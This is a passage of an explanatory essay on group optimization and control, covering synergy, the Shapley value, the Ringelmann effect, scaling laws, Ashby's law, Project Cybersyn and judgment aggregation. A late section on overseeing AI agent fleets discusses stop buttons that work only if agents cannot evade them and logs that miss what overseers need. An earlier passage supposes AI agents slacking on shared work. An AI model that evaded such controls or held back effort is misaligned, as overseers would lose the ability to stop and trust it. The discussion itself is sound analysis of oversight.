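Riedl stresses that the study doesn't test whether a team beats a single agent. In this game a team almost certainly wouldn't, because one agent that controlled the total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. In preliminary runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent. A group can therefore have real synergy even when its size makes the task harder.

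### Information is not steering

If two people each toss a coin and note whether the coins match, the tosses provide one bit of synergy about the result, but neither person steers it. Conversely, two agents that always pick 8 in the earlier number game exert 6 bits of optimization, but the mutual information is zero because the outcome never varies, leaving no uncertainty to reduce. These information measures also don't depend on which outcome anyone wants, so a saboteur's choices can carry as much information about whether a plane lands safely as the pilot's do.

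A decomposition can therefore test whether a group's behavior carries information about an outcome that no member's behavior carries alone. The answer still depends on choices about what counts as a part, which target to use, over what time, and how to measure redundancy. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory doesn't settle these choices. Finding out whether the group causes the outcome takes an intervention. Some evidence from interventions exists for the subsystems of a single model. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) reports that synergy between a language model's components is concentrated in its middle layers. According to Riedl and Rosas, disabling the more synergistic components harms performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones.

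Synergy also leaves open who deserves the credit. Riedl and Rosas discuss an experiment in which people answered questions better with an AI assistant than without one, even when the AI couldn't answer the question alone. Perhaps the AI helped them remember something they already knew. Riedl and Rosas would still call that synergy, because by definition it includes knowledge that appears only when the two work together. But a person who remembers an answer after a hint might feel entitled to most of the credit, and the decomposition has no rule for dividing it.

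### The Shapley value

The best-known rule for dividing a joint result is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is calculated from what every possible subgroup could achieve. If the members join one at a time, each member's credit is the increase in the total when they arrive. A member's Shapley value is their average credit over every possible order of arrival.

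Suppose Ana designs furniture, and Ben and Chloe are equally good at building it. Ana and at least one builder can earn $60,000 together, and any other subgroup earns nothing. The three can join in six possible orders. In four of them, Ana joins after a builder and adds $60,000. In the other two, Ana joins first and adds nothing, and the builder who joins next adds $60,000. That builder is Ben in one order and Chloe in the other. Averaged over the six orders, Ana adds $40,000, and Ben and Chloe add $10,000 each.

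Averaging over orders removes the advantage of moving last. In the number game where both agents must pick 8, each gets 3 of the 6 bits. But this method requires knowing or guessing what each subgroup would have achieved alone, including many that never worked on their own. This is the same baseline problem as with the tidying robots.

The Shapley value gives members shares that always sum to the total, because that is one of Shapley's axioms. The others are that members who add equally to every subgroup get equal shares, that a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and that a member's share of two combined ventures is the sum of their shares in each. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

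So shares that add up are no evidence that the contributions did. If Ana, Ben and Chloe instead ran separate market stalls and earned $40,000, $10,000 and $10,000, whatever the others did, their Shapley values would be the same as in the furniture business. But if Ben left, the stalls' combined earnings would fall by $10,000, while the furniture business would lose nothing. If Ana left, the stalls would lose $40,000 and the furniture business would lose all its earnings.

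## Does an organization's output grow in step with its size?

We can usually only guess what the members of a group would have achieved alone, but for simple physical tasks an experimenter can measure it. In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Max Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled alone and in groups. One person averaged 63 kilograms. Three people together managed 160 and eight managed 248, just under half of the 504 expected from eight people pulling separately. Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) report these figures in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, but they mistakenly thought that Ringelmann was a German psychologist who had never published them. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, describe his original article, in which the comparison between individuals and groups was a side issue.

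Researchers have measured groups' output in units such as kilograms of pull or lines of code, not in bits of optimization. Twice the output may correspond to far more or far less than twice as many bits. But the things that reduce output, such as waiting, misunderstanding and slacking, would also weaken a group's ability to steer outcomes.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the pull lost in Ringelmann's groups is proportional to the number of pairs of people in them. Two people make one pair and lose 0.14 of one person's pull. Three people make three pairs and lose 0.45, and eight make 28 pairs and lose 4.1. If this continued, fifteen people would lose their entire pull, so the pattern must break down at some group size.

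*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) reports that pull on a rope did not grow in step with group size. In 17 groups of six male students, the pull per person fell when a second and a third student joined, but the fourth, fifth and sixth made no significant further difference. In another experiment, 36 blindfolded students each pulled with up to five confederates behind them, who grunted and swayed the rope but did not pull. Any loss had to come from reduced effort, because the students had no one else's pulling to coordinate with.

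Latane and his co-workers later did something similar with shouting. The table shows output per person as a percentage of what people achieved alone.

| Group size | Rope, 1880s | Rope, 1974, real group | Rope, 1974, pretend group | Shouting, 1979, real group | Shouting, 1979, pretend group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 66 | 82 |
| 3 | 85 | 82 | 85 | – | – |
| 6 | – | 78 | 86 | 36 | 74 |
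| 8 | 49 | – | – | – | – |

Students pulled a rope less hard in groups of two and three than alone, and the drop was about as large when they only believed others were pulling with them. Latane and colleagues conclude that reduced effort explains virtually all of the loss. That seems too strong for groups of six, where reduced effort explains 14 of the 22 percentage points lost. Latane and colleagues also criticize the design because students who weren't pulling watched those who were, so a student pulling alone had the largest audience and may have tried harder as a result.

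The shouting experiment kept the audience the same size. The students wore blindfolds and headphones playing recorded shouts, so they couldn't tell whether anyone else was shouting. About half of the loss came from reduced effort and half from poor coordination, although some of the loss attributed to coordination was acoustic, because sound waves partly cancel each other.

Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, and he may have been right about his workers. The 1974 experiment removed much of that problem, because its apparatus held the rope taut and kept feet from slipping, and everyone pulled on the same command.

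### Waiting, talking and staying consistent

People pulling a rope don't have to wait for one another's results. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that software is different, and that adding people to a late project makes it later. Training newcomers takes effort in proportion to their number, but the effort spent on communication can grow faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 1,225 for fifty.

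That is a worst case, since 49 links are enough to connect fifty people, managers included, in a reporting tree. But a message between engineers in different departments then passes through several other people, any of whom can delay or garble it.

Some work can't be split up however well people communicate. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can be shared among N workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, then

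speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95 percent of the job can be shared, no number of workers can finish it more than 20 times as fast as one. If only half can be shared, the workers can finish it at most twice as fast as one.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job, but the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors often take on larger problems. Suppose the sequential part takes up 5 percent of the available time and the rest of the work grows with the number of workers. A hundred workers then get through about 95 times as much as one, whereas on a fixed job Amdahl's formula gives them a speedup of only 17. A company with twice as many engineers could develop two airliners at once, even though Boeing couldn't have developed the 777 in a month by hiring fifty times as many. *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (2008) notes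 that truly proportional gains have proved difficult to achieve even with larger jobs.

Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, added a cost for keeping workers consistent with one another. Processors that hold copies of the same data have to keep updating each other, much as two engineers do when one of them moves a bracket. In the form given in *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), the output of N members relative to one member is

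C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

Here α represents contention, the delay from waiting for something that only one member can use at a time, and β represents the delay from keeping each pair of members consistent. If β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law and output levels off. If β is positive, output peaks at about √((1 − α)/β) members and then falls.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, output peaks at about 31 members, who together produce about nine times as much as one member. A hundred members produce only 6.3 times as much as one, slightly less than ten would.

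*Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies the formula to robots and users as well as processors, and argues that researchers have largely ignored what happens beyond the peak. Whether a company is near its peak depends on α and β, which can't be determined from an organization chart. The formula also treats α and β as constants, but managers reorganize partly to lower them, as Boeing tried to do by putting designers and factory planners on the same teams.

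### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly, since someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and write a contract. A manager who can tell an employee what to do avoids much of this. But organizing work becomes more costly as a firm grows, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. The firm therefore expands until arranging one more transaction internally costs as much as arranging it through the market. On this account, Boeing relied on outside suppliers for the 777 because beyond some point a contract was cheaper than more management.

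Oliver Williamson's 1967 model gives one reason why the cost of organizing rises. Suppose each layer of a hierarchy carries out 90 percent of what the layer above intended. The fifth layer below the top then carries out 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, of the original intention. If every manager supervises five people, that layer contains 3,125 workers, with 781 managers above them, and the workers do as much useful work as 1,845 perfectly directed ones would.

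Output in this example never peaks, because each new layer multiplies the number of workers by 5 and their useful work by 4.5. But the wage bill grows about fivefold, so eventually another layer costs more than it earns. The 90 percent figure is illustrative, and the real one depends partly on how much information managers can handle.

Williamson modeled how instructions lose content as they pass down a hierarchy. In a model Luis Garicano published in 2000, production workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who can pass the hardest ones further up. Suppose ten machine operators each face ten problems a day, nine of them routine. A specialist who can answer ten questions a day saves all ten operators from having to learn about rare faults. Twenty operators provide enough work for two specialists, who can divide the rare faults between them, so each has half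 as much to learn. The larger group therefore gets more use out of each person's training. Asking for help takes time, though, so the benefit depends on how easy communication is compared with learning.

### Where size helps

Specialization can make a group far more productive than the sum of its members. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes ten workers who divided pin-making into separate steps and could make 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought none of them could have made twenty working alone. By that estimate, the group made at least 240 times what its members could have made separately. But specialization stops adding to output per worker once every step has a full-time worker, and hiring another ten people then only doubles the number of pins.

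Larger organizations can also spread fixed costs over more output. An airliner costs about as much to design whether the manufacturer sells one or a thousand. Knowledge is especially easy to spread this way because using it doesn't use it up. The economist Paul Romer built this into a theory of growth in 1990. A firm that doubles its factories, materials and workers can use its old designs in the new factories, so its output should double even if the designs stay the same. If it also improves the designs, output more than doubles.

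Susanto Basu and John Fernald concluded in 1997 that a typical American industry has constant or slightly decreasing returns to scale, so doubling all its inputs roughly doubles its output. But firms choose their size, and a firm that would be badly run at twice its size has a reason not to double. Such estimates therefore can't show what would happen if someone enlarged a randomly chosen firm.

Experimenters can vary group size at random. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Mao, Mason and colleagues assigned 258 people to 47 teams of 1 to 32 members. Each team had an hour to find and map typhoon damage reported in 1,567 tweets. The researchers scored the maps on completeness and accuracy, with 1 as a perfect score.

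People in the largest teams put in about 30 percent less effort than people working alone, although their pay depended partly on the team's performance. They also spent less time classifying damage and more on the easier job of dismissing irrelevant tweets. Larger teams still got better results than smaller ones.

To test whether working together helped, Mao and colleagues pooled the reports of randomly chosen people who had worked alone. These pooled groups generally beat small teams. But as the groups grew, duplicates and errors accumulated, and their score peaked at about eight person-hours of work. Real teams of 16 or more averaged 0.54, against 0.35 for pooled groups of similar size. The comparison somewhat favors the teams, because a single editor might have removed many of the duplicates from the pooled reports. The experiment also had only four teams of 16 and four of 32. Still, it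 shows that a team can beat the pooled work of people working alone, even when each team member tries less hard.

### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects provide much larger samples, because they keep a record of every change to the code and who made it. Two research groups have drawn opposite conclusions from such records. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that output grows roughly as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so doubling a typical team multiplies its output by about 2.5. Ingo Scholtes and co-workers studied 58 other projects, with more than 30,000 contributors, and found that output per person falls as the team grows. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a reply from the first group, attributes the disagreement to the choice of projects. Most of the first group's projects had fewer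 than 50 contributors, while all of Scholtes's had more.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying both groups' methods to both sets of projects. By Sornette's method, output grew faster than team size in 147 of 148 of Sornette's projects and in 55 of 58 of Scholtes's. By Scholtes's method, it did so in 29 of 159 of Sornette's projects and in none of Scholtes's. The results therefore depended much more on the method than on the projects.

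Both methods were probably biased. Sornette's group used only periods in which the relationship between team size and output was statistically clear, which tends to exclude periods with almost no relationship. Scholtes's group included the first months of each project, when a few founders may upload code they wrote earlier, making small teams look unusually productive. When Gut and Goldman corrected for both biases and applied the methods to all the projects, the gap between the two groups' results shrank from 99 percentage points to 49.

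Some of the remaining gap may come from how the groups counted team members. Sornette's group counted people who were active in the same five days over which it measured output. Just before a release, more people may turn up and each may also do more, so larger teams can appear to make individuals more productive. Scholtes's group counted everyone active in the previous 295 days, including people who fixed one bug and left. They lower the average output per person without slowing anyone down.

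*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022), a later paper co-written by Scholtes, examined 201 projects selected to cover the full range of team sizes. Output in this sample was clearly subadditive. With two measures of collaboration held constant, doubling team size was associated with 22 to 30 percent less output per member, so total output would rise by 40 to 56 percent rather than 100.

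Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the central analyses for ten projects, using four different tools to extract the data. Output per member fell with team size every time, so the result is unlikely to be due to the quirks of one tool. But all four versions used the same method of analysis and counted changes to code without measuring how useful they were.

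Increasing returns have better support in small teams. When Gote and colleagues left out their controls for collaboration, two of their eight measures suggested that output per member peaks in teams of 7 or 19. Gut and Goldman cite research on projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which output grew faster than team size, though the effect weakened above ten members. Another study they cite, on commercial software, mostly found no clear increasing or decreasing returns. The exceptions included projects written in Java and Visual Basic, which showed increasing returns.

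### The task, communication and incentives

Some of the shortfall comes from the task and would remain even if every member were tireless and perfectly informed. Ingham and colleagues note that at the 1972 Olympics the fastest coxed eight was only 6 percent faster than the fastest coxed four. This is largely because water resists a larger, faster boat more strongly. Steps that have to happen in sequence also limit how much extra members can help, even when the members are AI agents. This limit, described by Amdahl's law, held down the speedup of AI teams tested by Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*.

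Communication overhead depends more on how people organize the work. In Scholtes's projects, the fall in output per person was linked to how densely developers edited one another's code, which *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats as a sign of growing coordination overhead. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), AI agents spent 12 percent of their working time on coordination in organizations with one specialist and 30 percent in those with eight. This growth was much closer to what would be expected in a hierarchy than in a network where everyone talks to everyone. The time was not all wasted, since teams that barely coordinated did worse than average, as did teams that coordinated heavily.

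Brooks's count of pairs also overstates how much AI agents communicate. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) found that the number of messages initially grew with the square of team size, mostly because of an opening round of introductions. In larger teams the growth leveled off, and agents addressed the whole group instead of writing to each colleague. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, gave the same web-development tasks to between 1 and 32 agents. The amount of text processed per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but the total for a task still kept rising as agents were added.

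Incentives account for the rest, and they don't depend on size alone. Latane and colleagues point out that if a group divides its reward equally and nobody can see who did what, each of n members gets back only 1/n of what their effort adds. Yet Israeli kibbutzim, which shared both work and rewards, got 21 percent more milk per cow in 1963 than the rest of the country's herds. The comparison doesn't control for differences in land, equipment or skill, but it suggests that a group can share rewards without ruining its output.

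AI agents could avoid this problem if they have no reason to save effort. But if developers train an agent to value its share of the team's reward and to limit its own computing, the same 1/n arithmetic applies. Removing the motive to slack also doesn't remove the Ringelmann effect. *Scaling of speed with group size in cooperative transport*, a study of ants, cites experiments in which ant-like robots cleaned a surface. In larger groups, the robots got in one another's way more, and each cleaned less efficiently.

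## How much can an institution control?

Much of what institutions do is keep something steady while circumstances change. A water authority tries to prevent floods, and a central bank tries to hold inflation near a target. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), proved that a controller's variety, meaning the number of different responses it has available, limits this kind of control.

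### Ashby's game

Ashby described a game in which two players, a disturbance and a regulator, use a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator's goal is to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible, whichever rows the disturbance picks.

Suppose the rows are the eight levels, from 1 to 8 feet, that a reservoir might reach overnight. The columns are a gatekeeper's two options in the morning, which are to leave the water alone or lower it by 1 foot. A good plan is to lower the water whenever the level is an even number of feet. Levels 1 and 2 then both end at 1 foot, levels 3 and 4 at 3 feet, and so on, which leaves four possible results instead of eight.

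No plan can get down to three. Either response, used on its own, turns different starting levels into different final levels. So each final level can come from at most one starting level per response, or two in all, and eight starting levels need at least 8/2 = 4 final ones. If we express each variety as a logarithm, the division becomes a subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

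For the reservoir, Ashby's law of requisite variety gives 3 − 1 = 2 bits, or four levels. The keeper would need eight responses to hold the water at a single level.

The proof assumes that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same. A spillway that drains everything above 4 feet breaks this assumption, because levels 4 to 8 all become 4 without anyone acting. A keeper who acts afterward can then reduce the remaining four levels to two. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an introduction to the principle, therefore subtracts a further term for this kind of passive buffering.

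In other ways the game makes the keeper's task easier than it would be in practice, because the keeper always sees the exact level and never makes a mistake. Like the information measures discussed earlier, the game doesn't account for whether the outcomes are good.

### What observation is worth

Real regulators often don't know exactly what they are facing. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much observation can contribute. They measure disorder by entropy, the average uncertainty about a system's state, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely water levels. Their result is

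entropy removed ≤ the most any controller could remove without observing + information gathered

The information a controller gathers is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action. In the main example, a system is in state 0 or state 1, and a controller can flip it or leave it alone. If the two states are equally likely, a controller that can't see the system can't reduce its entropy, because the states are still equally likely after a flip. A controller that sees the state can turn every 1 into a 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong 11 percent of the time, the controller gathers only half a bit. The system then ends up in state 1 11 percent of the time, so the controller removes half a bit of entropy.

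The bound follows from grouping occasions by the action the controller takes. Within each group, the controller behaves exactly like a blind controller that always takes that action, so it can't remove more entropy than the best blind controller could. Observation helps by sorting the occasions into groups in which the state is less uncertain to begin with, and the information gathered measures how much uncertainty the sorting removes.

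The reservoir keeper can't remove any entropy without knowing the water level, because lowering every level by the same amount leaves the levels just as spread out. If the keeper has only two responses, the choice between them can carry at most 1 bit of information about the level, so at least 2 of the original 3 bits of entropy remain, in agreement with Ashby's law. A keeper with eight responses who knows only whether the level is odd or even also can't remove more than 1 bit. An institution that acquires new powers without learning more about what it regulates may therefore gain no control.

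### How one bit can unlock a thousand

John Wentworth has asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. In simple examples the number can be arbitrarily large, although Touchette and Lloyd's formula seems to imply that it is one.

Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches in random positions. It sets them all as instructed only if the operator first enters the right password, which is either 0 or 1. An operator who knows the password can set every switch and remove 1,000 bits of entropy. An operator who guesses is right half the time and removes 500 bits. One bit of observation therefore lets the operator remove 500 more bits, and adding switches can make this gain as large as we like.

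The two results are consistent because "the most any controller could remove without observing" covers every possible starting distribution. In one of these, the password is always 0, and an operator who enters 0 without looking removes all 1,000 bits. The bound for the original panel is therefore 1,000 + 1 bits, and the operator who knows the password stays within it. Touchette and Lloyd's fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains why the bound has to be this high. Once the operator learns that the password is 0, they are in the same situation as if it were always 0, so they can achieve whatever an operator could achieve there without looking.

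The bound is therefore very loose for systems that work like locks. A similar bound on expected utility would be even looser, because a blind controller that may choose its starting point can choose the state and action with the largest possible gain, and observation can't improve on that.

In many institutions, a short message can have a large effect. A general's one-word order can move a division because other people have already trained the soldiers, drawn up the plans and agreed to obey. The word carries one bit if the only alternatives are "go" and "stay". Most of the optimization comes from the arrangement that makes the order effective, much as a president's power depends on people regarding the government as legitimate.

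### Two regulators, from two responses to four

Suppose a second gatekeeper joins the first, and each has two responses, or 1 bit of variety. What they can do together depends on their gates.

| Keepers and gates | Possible drops in feet | Joint variety in bits | Fewest final levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One keeper, one 1-foot gate | 0, 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Two keepers sharing that gate | 0, 1 | 1 | 4 |
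| Two keepers, each with a 1-foot gate | 0, 1, 2 | 1.58 | 3 |
| Two keepers, one with a 1-foot gate and one with a 2-foot gate | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |

The keepers' separate varieties add up only in the last row. If they share a gate, the new keeper adds no variety. If they have identical gates, two of their four combinations have the same effect, because it doesn't matter which keeper opens a gate when only one does.

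The result also depends on what they observe. With the 1-foot and 2-foot gates, they don't have to talk to each other. If one opens the 1-foot gate at even levels and the other opens the 2-foot gate at levels 3, 4, 7 and 8, the water always ends at 1 foot or 5 feet. But if both can see only whether the level is odd or even, they have 1 bit of information between them and can't reduce the number of possible final levels below four.

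### Large tasks and small ones

Ashby's law concerns the number of responses a system has, regardless of their size. *From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) points out that a change of state may never be enough to withstand a large force. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, therefore require a system to have enough variety at every scale, where scale is the number of parts that act together. An army of ants may have plenty of small responses, but it can move a large object only if many ants coordinate.

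Suppose four workers each choose between two equally likely actions. If they act independently, they have 4 bits of variety at scale one, for tasks that need only one worker, and none at larger scales. If they work in two pairs whose members always act together, they have 2 bits at scale one and 2 bits at scale two, for tasks that need two workers. If all four always act together, they have 1 bit at each of the four scales. The total is 4 bits in every case. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call this the sum rule. As long as each worker's own behavior stays equally varied, the group can gain variety for large tasks only by losing variety for small ones.

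They apply this to government. If every town has different educational needs, a school policy set entirely at the national level can't meet them. But it would be just as ineffective for each city to set its own trade policy, or to regulate a company that operates in many cities. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018) argues more generally that hierarchy and central control create large-scale coordination but limit variety at smaller scales. That limit would remain even if every instruction reached the bottom intact, so it is a separate problem from the loss of control between layers that Williamson modeled.

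Still, an institution doesn't have to match every small disturbance. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of a surface that deflects raindrops without responding to each one. An institution can also raise its total capacity to respond by hiring people or training them to do more. An institution that fails the multiscale law's test is unsuited to its task, but one that passes at every scale may still fail because it has enough responses and chooses the wrong ones.

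### Beer's viable system and Chile's Project Cybersyn

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, turned Ashby's law into a design for institutions. A board of directors can't have a separate response to everything its workforce encounters, so Beer concluded that working units should deal with most problems themselves and pass only the exceptions upward. His viable system model has five functions that he thought every organization needs to survive in a changing environment.

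| Function | What it does | Example in an aircraft manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Does the work | Teams that design and build parts of the aircraft |
| System 2 | Stops the units from disrupting one another | A common schedule and a shared digital model |
| System 3 | Allocates resources and checks performance | Program managers |
| System 4 | Studies the outside world and the future | Staff who study what airlines will want |
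| System 5 | Sets the purpose and settles conflicts between present and future needs | The board |

Each working unit contains the same five functions on a smaller scale, so a wing team has its own coordination, management and view of what is coming. Ashby's law supports the general idea of leaving decisions to the units, but not the choice of five functions, which was Beer's own judgment.

Beer got a chance to try the model in 1971, when Fernando Flores, an official in Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile, asked him to help manage the industries that the government was nationalizing. The result was Project Cybersyn. Factories were to send a few production figures to Santiago each day by telex, and a computer would flag unusual changes. It would alert the factory first, and a higher level only if the problem persisted past an agreed time. The plan also included a simulator of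 the economy and a futuristic operations room where officials could see the results. In a market economy, prices do part of this coordination.

When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks that were still running. This probably helped the government to hold out, but the strike ended only after Allende had brought military officers into the cabinet. The network was the part of Cybersyn that helped most, and a fast way to exchange messages would have been useful under almost any theory of management.

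The full Cybersyn system never ran. The operations room remained a prototype, and many factories sent their figures late or not at all. The historian Eden Medina describes a cement factory whose director discovered a coal shortage and went to the mine to solve the problem. Cybersyn's warning of a possible shortage arrived days later. A military coup in September 1973 ended the project along with the government.

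We can't tell from Cybersyn whether Beer's model would have let a government run an economy. Chile's shortages and very high inflation in 1973 don't refute the model, since an incomplete reporting system for state factories had little influence over wages, prices or foreign credit. The project shows that an institution can have far more variety on paper than it can use, because a warning that arrives after the problem has been solved doesn't improve anyone's control.

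### Is the law more than a truism?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as an empirical truth may miss better ways to design a controller. For example, someone convinced that only variety can defeat variety might hire more gatekeepers when a spillway would do. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* defends the law as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. Both can be right, because the law follows from its assumptions, but whether a particular institution meets them is an empirical question.

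The variety an institution faces is also hard to measure. The reservoir has eight levels if we measure in feet but 96 if we measure in inches. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam avoid this problem by counting two states of the environment as different only if they require different responses. That is the right count, but we have to know which states require different responses before we can use the law. An engineer can work this out for a reservoir, but economists disagree about it for a central bank, so a precise figure for the bank's requisite variety would be spurious.

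Even a reliable count gives only an upper limit on what an institution can control. If a ministry has fewer responses than it needs and nothing to buffer it, we can predict that it will sometimes fail. If it has enough, we still don't know whether its staff will notice the problem, agree on what to do or want to solve it.

People often go further and claim that a good regulator must also understand what it regulates. They usually cite Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Conant and Ashby say that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system, meaning that it has the same structure. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that the original paper makes misleading claims and doesn't clearly state what it shows.

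The theorem assumes that the regulator can see the system's state and that the regulator's goal is to make the outcome as predictable as possible. Among the best strategies, the simplest ones always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby call a fixed rule of this kind a model. For the reservoir, the rule is "open the gate at even levels". If a spillway already keeps the water at a single level, the simplest rule is to do nothing, which the keeper can follow without paying attention. The theorem doesn't show that a regulator has to contain a map of the system or be able to predict what the system will do next.

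*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers on artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. It proves a different theorem, under which an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial. The theorem leaves open what is inside the regulator. For institutions, Touchette and Lloyd's bound is more informative. If a ministry removes more disorder from the economy than any blind policy could, its actions must carry at least as much information about the economy as the extra disorder removed. That information may be spread among thousands of officials and not written down anywhere.

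### Overseers of AI agents

In 2026 several writers applied these ideas to companies that use large numbers of AI agents. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing such agents, argues from Ashby's law and the good regulator theorem that human oversight has limits. It cites practitioners who report that human review breaks down at the speed and scale of AI agents. These practitioners want machines to handle the variety while people set boundaries and take responsibility for the consequences.

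*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that an audit at a single point in time can't be the only check on a fleet of agents that choose their own ways of working, because the agents keep producing new behavior afterward. The paper rightly describes this as an application of Ashby's law and not a proof, because nobody has counted how many of the agents' actions call for different responses. A thousand harmless variations on the same task may not need different responses.

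Ashby's law also doesn't imply that an overseer needs as many responses as the agents have behaviors. A button that stops any agent adds one response, but it leads to the same outcome in every situation, like the spillway. As long as the agents can't evade it, one button can halt any kind of misbehavior. It also halts useful work, and if eight kinds of error need eight different corrections, the button supplies none of them. Restrictions that the company sets in advance, such as denying agents access to its bank account, limit the damage without anyone having to respond.

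An overseer who can stop an agent still has to know when to do so. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* points out that a legal requirement can guide oversight only if somebody can measure whether the agents are meeting it, and if the measurement leads to a decision and an intervention. Suppose an agent may share customers' data only with their consent, and its log records every transfer but nothing that bears on consent. However often the overseer reads the log, it won't help them decide which transfers to stop for lack of consent.

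## Can a group have coherent goals?

Suppose three keepers now run the reservoir and vote on where to hold the water. The first ranks the levels low, medium, high. The second ranks them medium, high, low. The third ranks them high, low, medium, because a high level is best for boating and a low one would at least allow repairs to the dam. Low then beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low, each by two votes to one. The keepers could vote to move the water from high to medium, from medium to low, and from low back to high, with a majority for every step.

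The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the 18th century. As with the gene variants that displace one another in a cycle, the group has no ranking by which to measure its joint optimization power. If the three levels are equally likely in the baseline and the water ends up low, the keepers have exerted 1.58 bits if we start the circle at low, 0.58 if we start at high and 0 if we start at medium. Each of these is the score by one keeper's own ranking.

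### The discursive dilemma

Votes about facts can go wrong in a similar way. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court case devised by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
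|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge's answers are consistent, the court, by majority vote, accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The court must either accept the contradiction or overrule the majority on at least one question.

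List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. They asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member's own opinions are complete and consistent.
- It gives every member's opinions equal weight.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
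- The group's answers are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

No rule can meet all of them if the questions include two unrelated claims and whether both are true.

The court case proves this for three judges. Two of the judges support each of three claims: that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant is not liable. A rule that treats all judges and all claims alike has to accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the defendant would then be liable for breaking a contract that didn't exist.

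The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar theorem about rankings in 1951. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three further conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two. And no member can be a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

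In a sequel that is also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) rewrite preferences as judgments, such as "low water is better than medium", which turns the keepers' circle into a discursive dilemma. But neither Arrow's theorem nor List and Pettit's follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's requires equal weight for all members, which is a stronger condition than ruling out a dictator, but it doesn't need Arrow's condition about unanimous preferences. List (2009) explains in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that later theorems about judgments include Arrow's as a special case, at least when nobody is indifferent between options.

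A group's numerical estimates can also conflict. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's number of workers, its output per worker and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but the panel's medians are not, and neither are its averages. The median estimates of 26 million workers and €106,000 per worker imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

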